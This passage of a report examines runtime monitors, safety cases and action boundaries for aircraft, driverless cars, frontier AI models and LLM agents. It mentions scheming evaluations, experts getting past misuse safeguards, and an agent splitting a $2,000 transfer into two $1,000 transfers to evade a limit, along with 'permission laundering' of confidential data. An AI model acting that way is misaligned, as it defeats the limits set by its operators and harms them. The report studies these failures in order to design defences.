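u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_fallback, with λ = e^(−βh)

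Far from a limit, h is large and λ is close to 0, so the pilot has full control. At the limit, h is 0 and λ is 1, so the fallback has full control. The constant β sets how sharply control passes from one to the other.

The team ran 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, g-force and position. For example, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly past both limits. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 scenarios, but the measured g-force went slightly outside its limits of 0.2 and 4 g because the real aircraft responded in more complicated ways than the model. Under ASTM's definition, exceeding 4 g would be a failure if that was the true safety limit, but acceptable if it was a threshold with a margin beyond it.

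The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits, and the system acted earlier than necessary near the floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and no limit covered this. Even without these problems, 14 successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%, if the scenarios were independent trials. The lead researcher also runs a company that sells safety technology for robots. The tests are good evidence that the method works on a full-sized jet against a determined pilot, but a neural network might fail in ways that a test pilot wouldn't think of.

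### What the FAA and EASA accept

When ASTM published F3269-21, it said there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with functions of this kind, though the FAA took part in writing the standard. An FAA software specialist co-wrote the paper with Nagarajan and colleagues, and contributed an example in which runtime assurance supervises an autopilot that learns in flight. If the autopilot tries an unsafe manoeuvre, the fallback takes over, and the pilot can disengage the whole system. Cofer described the goal as a standard good enough for the FAA to let the untrusted function evolve without recertifying the drone.

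The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a more flexible approval route, called the specific category, for drones of intermediate risk. The operator assesses the risk of a particular mission, and the requirements depend on the result. Nagarajan and colleagues say that a runtime monitor can help reduce this risk. They describe a German design for a cargo drone that would fly over unpopulated areas. If the drone left its permitted area, the monitor would end the flight before it could reach a populated one. Approval would then depend mainly on limiting who could be hurt, and much less on how well the autopilot flies.

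Those accounts date from around 2021 and don't establish that either authority generally accepts runtime assurance in 2026. A drone maker that meets F3269 still has to show that the authority accepts the standard for its type of aircraft and operation, or agree on another way to meet the rules. The same question arises for military aircraft. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) describes neural network controllers as difficult or impossible to certify under the US criteria, and uses structured safety arguments to apply those criteria to a neural network with runtime assurance.

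### Wrong data and needless interventions

A correct monitor can still make a bad decision if its data are wrong. If the drone's GPS puts the fence 30 m away when it is 20 m away, the monitor will let the drone continue past the last point where it could brake in time. A faulty sensor can also trigger a dangerous recovery. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an F-16 whose navigation system has failed, so that Auto GCAS rolls it upside down and pulls towards the ground.

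ASTM's input checks are meant to prevent this. A compass reading of 400 degrees is impossible, so a range check rejects it. A reading of 90 degrees when the drone is heading 180 degrees passes that check, and the system needs a second source to detect the error. Auto GCAS has hardware and software tests for such failures, and doesn't activate if it detects one in a system it depends on. This avoids a harmful recovery but leaves the pilot without protection, so the untrusted controller must be unlikely to fail at the same time. A neural network that uses the same GPS as its monitor might fail when the monitor does.

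Needless interventions can also lead pilots to switch the protection off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery by Auto GCAS would probably be enough. The system's designers therefore put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions in their requirements. They gave pilots an off switch and a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying, and the system doesn't intervene during landing or refuelling. These choices leave some crashes possible, but they give pilots less reason to leave the system off.

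False alarms interrupt a drone's work even when it has no pilot. The drone may also switch rapidly between the untrusted controller and the fallback near the boundary, which wears out parts and makes the flight rough. Designers can keep the fallback in control until the drone is well clear, or blend the two controllers' commands as Singletary and colleagues did. Neither method removes the trade-off. In the drone example, allowing for wind and sensor error moved the trigger from 25.5 to 33.1 m, so the drone cannot fly at full speed in those 7.6 m even on calm days.

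### Hazards without a measurement and states without a fallback

Runtime assurance requires a number that a computer can check in time to intervene. Distance from a fence is such a number, but many harms have no equivalent. In FDA's example, a patient monitor's model estimates whether a patient is becoming unstable, and no other sensor supplies the right answer. A runtime monitor could reliably detect episodes the model missed only by diagnosing instability itself, which would require the same kind of evidence. Similarly, whether an AI agent's email is harmful may depend on facts that aren't in the message.

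Cofer asks more generally whether engineers can always make the monitor and fallback simpler to verify than the learned component. If they can't, runtime assurance only moves the difficulty of verification to the monitor and fallback. A partial answer is to monitor something related to the hazard. The taxiing system, for example, checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data. This check can reveal unfamiliar conditions, but it can't show that a particular estimate is wrong, and the network can also make mistakes on familiar images.

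Some machines have no safe state within reach. A car can usually stop and a helicopter can land, but an aeroplane has to keep flying and a ventilator has to keep running. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circling path for aeroplanes and a safe orbit for spacecraft. If finding a path is difficult, an unverified program can propose one, as long as a monitor checks it before use. The system stores the last path that passed and follows it if the program finds no new one. This fails if conditions change in the meantime, for instance if another aircraft crosses the path.

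Two hazards at once can also leave no good fallback. If a drone is about to hit the ground and cross a no-fly boundary, climbing straight ahead avoids the ground but enters the forbidden area. One experimental system deals with the more critical hazard first, as a pilot would, and may break the other limit. A combined system can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to develop, and there may be no such manoeuvre. Under ASTM's rule, the aircraft must stay out of these situations, because it may fly only where both a monitor and a fallback work. This can rule out the flights for which an adaptive controller would be most useful.

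## How a safety case argues that the boundary is adequate

A safety case is needed to argue that the boundary of a runtime monitor or a change plan is in the right place, because neither shows this by itself.

British regulators relied much more on safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator make a safety case for its own platform, because following general rules had not been enough.

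### The parts of a case

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle through a business park in dry weather and daylight, at up to 40 km/h. These conditions are the shuttle's operational design domain (ODD). The main claim in its safety case is that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk of injury within the ODD. The context defines the ODD and what counts as unreasonable risk. The argument divides the main claim into smaller ones and includes the reasons they are enough to support it. Each smaller claim needs evidence and usually rests on assumptions.

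At 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, a shuttle that takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 21.0 m to stop. The company therefore requires its detector, a neural network, to recognise people on the road from at least 25 m away.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | After the company replaces the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The shuttle stays within its ODD | Tests of the geofence, rain sensor and clock | The map is up to date | Survives if these parts don't use the detector |
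| 2. It detects people on the road at 25 m | Results on recorded pedestrians | The recordings resemble the route | Needs new evidence |
| 3. It then stops within 25 m | Track tests | The road allows braking at 4 m/s² | Needs new timing tests |
| 4. If the main computer fails, a separate controller stops the shuttle | Tests with deliberate faults | Vehicles behind can stop too | Survives if the detector can't interfere with the controller |
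| 5. The company finds and fixes problems in service | Audit of its reporting | Staff record every emergency stop | Survives if the reports would reveal the new detector's mistakes |

Claim 3 is easy to overlook because the brakes haven't changed. But suppose the new detector compares more video frames before it reports a person, which raises the reaction time to 0.9 seconds. The shuttle now needs 25.4 m to stop, so it no longer stops in time, even though the detector is more accurate. Engineers therefore have to trace an update through every claim that depends on the changed part.

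The company could also write claim 2 to cover future versions, much as a PCCP does, by stating that any detector that passes a named test finds people at 25 m. The safety case would then support a change envelope, but the company would have to defend the test, which is harder than defending one detector's result.

### What UL 4600 and AMLAS require

UL 4600 is a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. The standard requires a safety case and lists the topics, hazards and common mistakes that the case has to address, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. For many of the listed items, the maker may explain why they don't apply. An independent assessor checks the case. The maker must also work out how each change to the product affects the case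 and revise the case to match.

The long lists in UL 4600 make it harder to forget a known hazard. But a product can conform to the standard with a weak pass mark if the assessor accepts the reasons for it, so how strict the standard is in practice depends on the assessor.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, deals with claims about machine-learning components, such as claim 2. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021). It has six stages, each with a template for the matching part of the argument:

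1. State what the component does in the vehicle and which hazards it can contribute to.
2. Turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the model, such as recognising people at 25 m in low sun.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Justify the choice of model and how the developers trained it.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers have not seen.
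6. Show that it still meets its requirements once installed in the vehicle.

If the shuttle company retrains its detector for the same job, it can keep the first two stages but needs new evidence for the later ones. AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled examples before release, so it is much less useful for a system that learns in use.

### Measurements that can prove a claim false

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case, so that crossing the threshold shows that the claim is false. Kilometres driven per month is not an SPI, because no value would contradict the case.

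For claim 2, the company might state that the detector recognises people too late in at most one of every 10,000 encounters. It can check this by replaying recordings of everyone the shuttle came near. If the claim is true, 50,000 encounters should include no more than about five late detections. Seven could easily be bad luck, since a detector at the claimed limit would produce seven or more about one time in four. It would produce twelve or more only about one time in 180, so if the company finds that many, it should conclude that the claim is false. Most late detections hurt nobody, so the company can learn this before there is a crash.

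SPIs can also test assumptions. Suppose the company finds from the shuttle's logs that wet leaves have reduced its braking to 3.6 m/s². The assumption behind claim 3 is now false, but the claim is still true, because the shuttle can stop in 22.7 m. At 3 m/s² it would need 26.1 m, and the company would have to lower the speed limit or stop the service.

### Safety cases that change during operation

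A dynamic safety case includes such checks. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the idea in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). Engineers identify where the case is uncertain, monitor those points in operation, analyse how the data affect the argument, and change the case or the system in response.

In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2018), Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues automated part of this argument for software that reconfigures itself. Engineers write most of the argument before release but leave gaps for evidence about the configuration in use. Before the software changes its configuration, it verifies the new one against its requirements and fills the gaps with the results. The researchers tried this on simulated underwater vehicles and a currency-trading system. Zabolotnii goes further in *Trust Is Not a Score*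 (2026), proposing that AI agents pass such checks before each consequential action.

Software can recalculate the shuttle's stopping distance because engineers have written down how it depends on the brakes. People still have to review the argument, because software can't add a hazard that nobody thought of. There is little research on this for AI agents. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems and found only 14 that dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time.

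### Waymo's published case

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published more of its safety case than most companies. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains the method, and *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists the twelve criteria that form the branches of the case.

Some criteria concern the car's driving. For one, Waymo simulates conflicts started by other road users and compares its software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver, with a separate pass mark for each group of scenarios. For another, Waymo compares the predicted number of collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark. Other criteria concern Waymo's processes, such as whether staff have dealt with every known risk above "very low" on time.

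Waymo applies the criteria to each new release, meaning a specific combination of hardware and software for a specific service. The people responsible for each method report to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board can approve a release with restrictions, such as excluding dense fog, limiting the total mileage or introducing the software gradually.

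In the terms used for medical devices, Waymo gives each release a fixed-configuration approval. But the safety case is mainly an argument for the method of approval, meant to show that the first release and later ones will be acceptably safe if Waymo applies the method consistently. An update invalidates the twelve results but not necessarily this argument, and tests of the new release can still use data from earlier releases that behave similarly.

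Favarò and colleagues don't give the numerical targets, so outsiders know what Waymo measures but not what score a release must reach. Waymo (2025) reported that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case program and found that it met an industry guideline and an international standard. The audit covered how Waymo writes and manages its case and did not confirm that the cars are safe.

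Waymo's results on the road are much easier to judge. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. That implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small number, the reduction is probably at least 85% if the human benchmark is right. Waymo also reports 841 fewer crashes with any injury, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 instead of 1,025.

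This is strong evidence that Waymo's method has produced safe releases so far. It is weaker evidence for the newest release, which has driven few of those miles. The average injury rate can also be good even if a specific claim about the cars' behaviour is false. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times that school year, including five times after Waymo had updated the software to prevent it. These incidents barely affect the injury figures, but each one contradicts a claim that the cars obey school bus laws.

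### The UN regulation and California's rules

Vehicle law is moving in the same direction. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different treaties.

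The first is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries still have to put into national law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start that process but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing. The second, provisionally numbered UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to those countries on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

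According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires a maker to:

- run a safety management system
- test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- write a safety case showing that the system can safely do all of the driving
- monitor the vehicles in service and report problems

The safety management system covers how the company assigns responsibility for safety, handles risks and controls changes. It must cover the vehicle's whole life and undergo audits (Xinhua, *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). This matters for updates because an authority that approves a car is also trusting the company to manage software it hasn't written yet. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said that both texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring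 than on pass/fail tests.

That makes the rules flexible, but two authorities could judge the same case differently. The drafters are already working on amendments, and in October the European Commission proposed, among other things, that makers have a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures (GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal). One bad update can reach every car at once, which rarely happens with mechanical faults.

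Since April 2026, California has required a safety case for a permit to test or deploy driverless vehicles. This goes further than the US government, which was still collecting comments on voluntary guidance that might include a chapter on safety cases. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) will evaluate the substance of each case and may bring in outside experts, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). Companies objected that the DMV was asking for more than a safety case as UL 4600 defines it, but the DMV kept the requirement.

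California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists seven changes that require a company with a deployment permit to apply again with an updated safety case. They include a new area, a new type of road, a new vehicle model, different operating hours and an increase of more than 15 mph in top speed. For most light vehicles, the company must also drive at least 25,000 more test miles.

Software updates are not on the list, so a company can replace the neural network driving its taxis without applying again if the operating conditions stay the same, but it has to apply again to run them an hour later at night. California has in effect approved an ODD and left the choice of software version to the company. The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit if the cars become dangerous, but unlike the FDA, it doesn't agree in advance on a test for each update.

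### Safety cases for frontier AI models

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, began adapting safety cases in about 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests these models, has published templates and worked examples with outside researchers. Most of the arguments rest on one of two claims: that the model can't do serious harm, or that safeguards would stop it or its users from doing so.

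*Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024), which has co-authors from AISI, presents an argument of the first kind. Its main claim is that a model's hacking abilities don't create unacceptable risk. The developer first describes how an attacker might use the model, for example to find and exploit a flaw in a company's network, and then chooses test tasks that stand in for each step of the attack. If the model fails those tasks, the developer argues that the model would be little help in the real attack.

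The argument assumes that the test tasks are no harder than the real tasks they represent, and that the testers got the best performance the model was capable of. The second assumption can become false without any change to the model, if someone later finds better prompts or gives the model better tools.

Google DeepMind used the same type of argument for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) tested whether models could get around oversight and reason about their own situation. No tested model showed worrying levels of either ability, so the paper argued that those models almost certainly couldn't cause severe harm by scheming.

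A new version can remove the basis for such a claim. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model could do this, but it added classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and strengthened its protection against theft of the model. The argument for releasing the model then depended on those safeguards.

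*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes how to make that kind of argument. An imaginary developer pays experts to try to get past its safeguards and records how much effort they need. The developer then uses a mathematical model to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up and how much harm would remain. It repeats the tests after release. If attacks become easier, the estimated risk rises and the developer has to respond, so the estimate works like an SPI.

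If the developer keeps the same classifiers for its next model, some of that evidence may still hold. But a more capable model gives more help to anyone who gets past them, so protection that was enough for the old model may be too little for the new one. Replacing the shuttle's detector left the route, the speed and the list of hazards unchanged, whereas a new AI model can change the list of hazards.

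### Nimrod and the problem of confirmation

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the existing one had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. More than 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" when the manufacturer presented its work as finished.

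Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who are asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as traditional hazard analysis does. She also found little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

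Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and he suggested calling them "risk cases" so that writers would start by looking for danger. Some organisations also separate the writers from the people whose work they describe. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo has independent safety specialists write its case and another internal reviewer check it for bias, though all of them depend on Waymo for their jobs. These measures answer part of Leveson's criticism, but they don't supply the missing evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. That evidence would be hard to collect because industries that adopt safety cases usually change other practices at the same time.

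### How confident to be, and what could be wrong

A regulator who reads a safety case also has to decide how much to believe it. Suppose the main claim depends on ten smaller ones, and assessors are 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Assessors rarely know how the doubts are related, and the 95% figures are themselves usually expert judgements.

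*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway of NASA, 2017) reviews proposed ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument. It shows that these methods can give implausible answers and recommends against relying on them without more validation. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues had similar difficulty putting numbers on their confidence in a safety argument about a frontier model's hacking risk, but trying to agree on numbers helped them find weaknesses in the argument.

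The Assurance 2.0 approach, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020), puts more weight on finding such weaknesses. Authors and reviewers search for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. They record each defeater in the case, then refute it, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the remaining risk. This answers Leveson's objection more directly than independent authorship does, because writing the case now includes looking for ways the system could be unsafe.

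The shuttle's safety case has a defeater. All five claims could be true and the shuttle could still hit a child who steps out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead, because the van would have hidden the child at 25 m. The company could add a claim that the shuttle never exceeds 25 km/h beside parked vehicles, since it can stop from that speed in 9.5 m. A child who appears 5 m ahead would still be in danger, so the company would have to slow the shuttle further or argue that this risk is acceptable.

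Bloomfield and Rushby want the search for doubts to continue until no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. A company might come close to this for a shuttle on one fixed route, because staff can walk the route and look for places where a child might appear. But developers of a general-purpose AI model can't list everything people will use it for.

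## What an action boundary needs, and whether agents can meet it

A company can list an agent's uses more easily if it gives the agent only a few tools. Suppose an online shop handles complaints with an agent that can read and send email, issue refunds and edit customer records. The shop keeps the model, instructions and tools fixed, but each complaint is different, and the agent works out its own series of tool calls for each one.

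Even identical requests can lead to different actions. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office-type tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same request, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means that every run was identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87. The details the models filled in, such as dates and search terms, scored 0.69, or 0.52 when the request was vague. Most of these differences were harmless. For example, a search for "alice" finds the same contact as "Alice". But the amount of a refund is also a detail that an agent might fill in, and variation there could send a customer the wrong sum.

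Those were older models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released up to mid-2026 and reduced random variation as far as the models' settings allowed. The agents still chose similar kinds of action in varying order. Order can matter to the shop, because an agent can notice an earlier refund in time only if it reads the customer's record before paying. The newest models broke far fewer customer-service rules than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

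### Five conditions for an action envelope

Runtime assurance can tolerate this variation. A monitor could keep the drone behind its fence whatever the neural network proposed, but only because the drone met five conditions. The shop's agent meets them for some actions and not for others:

| Condition | Drone near a fence | $80 refund | Email to a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers can write down the boundary | Stay behind the fence | Pay at most $100 | "Don't mislead" has no exact test |
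| The monitor can observe what matters before the action | Position and speed | Order and payment records | Only if the shop's records contain the facts |
| The monitor can intervene in time | Checks every 0.1 seconds | Holds the call before payment | Holds the email before sending |
| A safe fallback exists | Brake | Don't pay yet | Don't send yet |
| Engineers can predict what a permitted action will do | Laws of motion | $80 leaves the account | Depends on the reader |

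An agent's actions are easier to check in time than a drone's. A drone keeps flying while its monitor calculates, but a refund happens only when the payment system receives the call. A monitor between the agent and the payment system can therefore take a second or an hour to decide, as long as the agent has no other way to move the money.

The agent can also usually fall back on doing nothing and asking a person. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes budgets for tool calls, time and risk for agents that run computer networks. When a budget runs out, the agent must stop, ask for help or undo its work. Stopping halfway through a task can still do harm. If the agent has paid a refund but not recorded it, an employee may pay the customer again. The shop could prevent this by combining the payment and the record in a single tool call.

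### When permitted actions add up

An agent limited to $100 per refund can still pay out $20,000 by issuing 200 refunds of $100. In an example from *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a chatbot without tools refused to transfer $2,000 because the limit was $1,000 per transaction. When run as an agent with a transfer tool, it made two transfers of $1,000.

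The shop can repair this with a cumulative budget. If T is the total that the agent has already refunded today, the monitor allows a refund of r dollars only if:

r ≤ 100 and T + r ≤ 2,000

Twenty refunds of $100 use up the $2,000 budget, and the monitor blocks the next one. The drone had to brake well before the fence, but the agent can stop paying at once, so every total up to $2,000 is a recoverable state and the shop needs no extra margin.

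The budget has to cover all the agents that spend the same money. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents, each with a limit of $50,000 per order, at a company willing to risk losing $250,000 a day. When a price alert prompted them all to buy at once, every order was within the $50,000 limit, but the amount at risk averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times. A shared budget that counted each order before it went out kept the company within its limit in all 300 runs. A cut-off that reacted to losses did worse. When losses were reported to it late, the total reached 2.2 times the company's limit, because the agents kept buying during the delay.

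Such a budget depends on a good estimate of what each action could cost. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charged each order against the budget at 52% of its value, a loss that only one order in 20 would exceed. With half that charge, the agents went over the limit in 32% of runs. They also went over it in 59% of runs when the event that triggered the buying made orders harder to reverse, and the company recovered 25% of their value instead of 75%.

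The budget also blocked most of the orders in the rush. A shop that discovered a serious product defect would have the same problem, because it might owe hundreds of customers a refund on the same day.

Information can't be totalled like money, so deciding whether an agent may send a file can require knowing where its contents came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an auditor summary totals but not the underlying invoices. The agent copies invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows the violation. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure, which it calls "permission laundering", in which an agent reads a confidential document, summarizes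 it and sends the summary outside the company.

A monitor can catch many such cases by recording which data went into each file and applying all of that data's restrictions to the file. If the record is incomplete, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built returns "unknown" instead of "allowed". *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports that single calls were easy to check but combinations of calls were hard. Running the checks added little overhead, and most of the effort went into writing the rules.

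Neither a budget nor a record of sources can show whether an email is misleading. An agent might write "Most customers find that a replacement part solves the problem" to a customer who is entitled to a refund. The sentence may be true, contain no private data and cost nothing to send, but still lead the customer to give up the refund.

### Limits a program can check, and limits that need judgement

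Many of the shop's aims need judgement but have a related limit that a program can check exactly:

| What the shop wants | What a program can check |
|---|---|
| The customer deserves the refund | The customer bought the item and has had no earlier refund for it |
| The money reaches the right person | It goes to the card that paid for the order |
| The email isn't misleading | Any refund amount or date in it matches the records |
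| The customer's new address is right | The address exists |

An agent could pass all four checks and still refund a customer who lied about a fault.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined how many of an agent's rules ordinary code could enforce. Across policies for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant, the paper found that code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). Almost all of these needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who is cancelling it.

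The other requirements concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. Under one rule, the airline agent was not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it, and no exact test settles what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest that a company could make the rule exact by requiring the customer to reply with the word "compensation", but the agent would then ignore a customer who wrote "I want my money back."

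The 74% is a share of rules, not a measure of the harm they prevent, and AI models wrote the medical policy. The checks clearly helped, though. When the rules were only in the agents' instructions, the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks. Better models did so less often, and the airline agent's rate fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5. With checks on the tools, the agents could not break these rules, and they completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues think the agents could still complete tasks because a blocked agent received an explanation and could look for a permitted way to finish.

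This benefit may shrink as rules accumulate. In *MetaAct* (2026), the rules blocked 35% of actions when only an agent's own set applied and 51% when several sets overlapped. In one test environment, agents saw the exact rule they had broken and still failed to correct most violations within two retries.

A person usually enforces the limits that need judgement, but people aren't reliable monitors either. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's actions, half of which were unsafe. Volunteers with an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the unsafe actions. Those who also saw the user's instructions and a full log approved 32.5%. A display that explained the combined effect of the agent's steps reduced this to 24%, though the drop from 32.5% could be due to chance. Volunteers with that display took about twice as long per decision as those with the ordinary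 prompt and rejected slightly more legitimate actions.

### The "AI Harness" result

A harness is the software between a model and its tools that decides whether and how to carry out each call the model proposes. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, work out mathematically what a harness must know and be able to do before anyone can guarantee its behaviour. Their description of it has six elements:

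- the proposals the model might make
- the information the harness has when it decides
- the interventions it can actually carry out
- the disturbances that may follow, and how the system responds to them
- the signals that confirm what happened
- the order of events

The model proposes a call. The harness observes the situation and then intervenes, for example by allowing, changing or holding the call. A disturbance, such as a payment system failing to respond, can occur only after this intervention. The system then moves to a new state, and the harness verifies the result. The harness can therefore base its decision on the proposal, but not on a fault that comes later.

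Suppose the shop's agent tried to pay an $80 refund, the connection dropped, and the agent now proposes to try again. If the first payment went through, a second would refund the customer twice, but if it failed, the agent should pay. The harness receives the same information in both cases.

Let C be a set of safe states, y what the harness observes and a the proposal. For each possible state x, let S(x, a) be the interventions that would keep the system in C whatever disturbance followed. A harness without memory can guarantee safety only if, for every y and a that can occur, at least one intervention is safe in all the states that fit them:

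⋂ S(x, a) ≠ ∅, over all x in C consistent with y and a

For the refund, S is {hold} if the first payment went through and {pay, hold} if it didn't. The only intervention in both sets is "hold". The harness can stay safe by holding the payment, but it can't guarantee that the customer gets the money.

This condition rules out a guarantee for any action whose safety depends on a fact the harness can't establish. Stricter rules don't help. The shop has to give the harness more information, such as the payment system's records, or an action that is safe either way, such as a payment request with a unique number that the payment system will process only once. There may be no such remedy for a misleading email. If the harness can't determine whether a claim about a product is true, it can guarantee safety only by holding every email that makes the claim.

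A language model's proposals depend on the whole conversation, but a designer might ignore this history and list everything the model could ever propose in a given state. In the paper's main theorem, Zhong and Zhu prove that even though this list is complete, a harness designed this way can never guarantee more than one that uses the history, and in the worst case it can guarantee nothing.

Suppose the agent proposes dollar refunds after reading a dollar invoice and yen refunds after reading a yen invoice, and each invoice matches its account. A designer who ignores the history must prepare for yen refunds on dollar accounts and dollar refunds on yen accounts, although neither occurs. If the harness can only pass proposals on, that designer can't guarantee safety for either account. Ignoring the history preserves the safety guarantee exactly when a single intervention is safe for all the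 histories the designer has merged.

A second theorem shows that a proposal can also supply missing information. If the harness can't see an account's currency, a proposal to refund yen shows that the account is in yen.

Both theorems assume a finite number of states and a complete list of possible proposals and disturbances. The designer must also keep every part of the history that affects what can happen next. These assumptions are hard to meet with a language model, which can propose almost any text. If the list has to include every proposal in every state, the harness can no longer use a proposal to infer anything about the state. Tracking which states are possible can also take a lot of computation. With N possible states, the harness may have to consider up to 2ᴺ − 1 combinations of them, or about a trillion for 40 states.

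Zhong and Zhu tested the common-intervention condition with models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-4 families. Each task required two, four or six updates through a simulated service with two servers. Only one server was valid at a time, using the other broke a rule, and the first attempt at an update could fail without any sign. The researchers replayed the same proposals with a complete harness and with three versions that each lacked something, for 1,800 episodes in all. In 428 of the 450 episodes for each version, the model made only proposals that suited the task:

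| Harness | Rule violations | Tasks finished | Tasks finished and verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 of 428 | 428 | 428 |
| Can't see which server is valid | 0 of 428 | 0 | 0 |
| Can use only one server | 0 of 428 | 410 | 410 |
| Can't check whether an update worked | 0 of 428 | 410 | None could be verified |

The complete harness never needed more than two attempts per update. The harness that had no information about which server was valid held every call, which was safe but useless. The harness with a single server finished most tasks because that server was usually valid, but nothing guaranteed that it would be.

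The simulation builds in the theory's assumptions, such as that holding is always safe and that a second attempt always works. The results therefore confirm that the theory describes this system, but they don't show that a real shop's tools would meet the theory's conditions, and they don't test the theorem about ignoring history. The guarantee also doesn't cover the other 22 episodes, about 5%, in which the model proposed something unsuitable.

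### Approving agents for narrow tasks

Hong and colleagues believe companies can safely use agents built for one kind of work, but that general-purpose agents are still too risky. If a company knows an agent's tasks and tools, it can list the rules in advance and enforce many of them in code. They reviewed 80 sets of tests for agent safety. Five of the 25 sets for specialized agents stated checkable rules for the agent as a whole, but none of the 55 sets for general-purpose agents did.

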